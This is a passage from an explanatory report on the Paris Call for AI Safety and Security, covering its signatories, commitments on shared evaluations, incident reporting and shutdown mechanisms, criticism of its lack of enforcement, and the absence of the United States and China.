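Two weeks earlier, on November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron had gathered about 50 participants, mostly by video, for talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists six countries that signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, though the US Treasury Secretary took part in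 the talks. The leaders of Britain and Japan also took part, but their countries are not among the six listed.

The signers promised to develop a common way of evaluating advanced AI, including whether people could lose control of it or misuse it with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), they also agreed to publish non-sensitive results and improve warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to create ways to shut down their systems.

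These promises address accidents and misuse much more than war. They do not limit how powerful an AI system may be. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA similarly complained that the text lacked means of enforcement. Still, the common tests and incident reports could become part of the verification a stronger agreement would need.

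The largest obstacle was the absence of the two leading AI powers. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has called for an international AI institution under the United Nations. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, told the UN that the United States "totally reject[s]" centralised international control of AI. A year later, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, President Trump and a group of technology executives reached an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation. Britain planned to raise AI again in 2027, when it would chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China.
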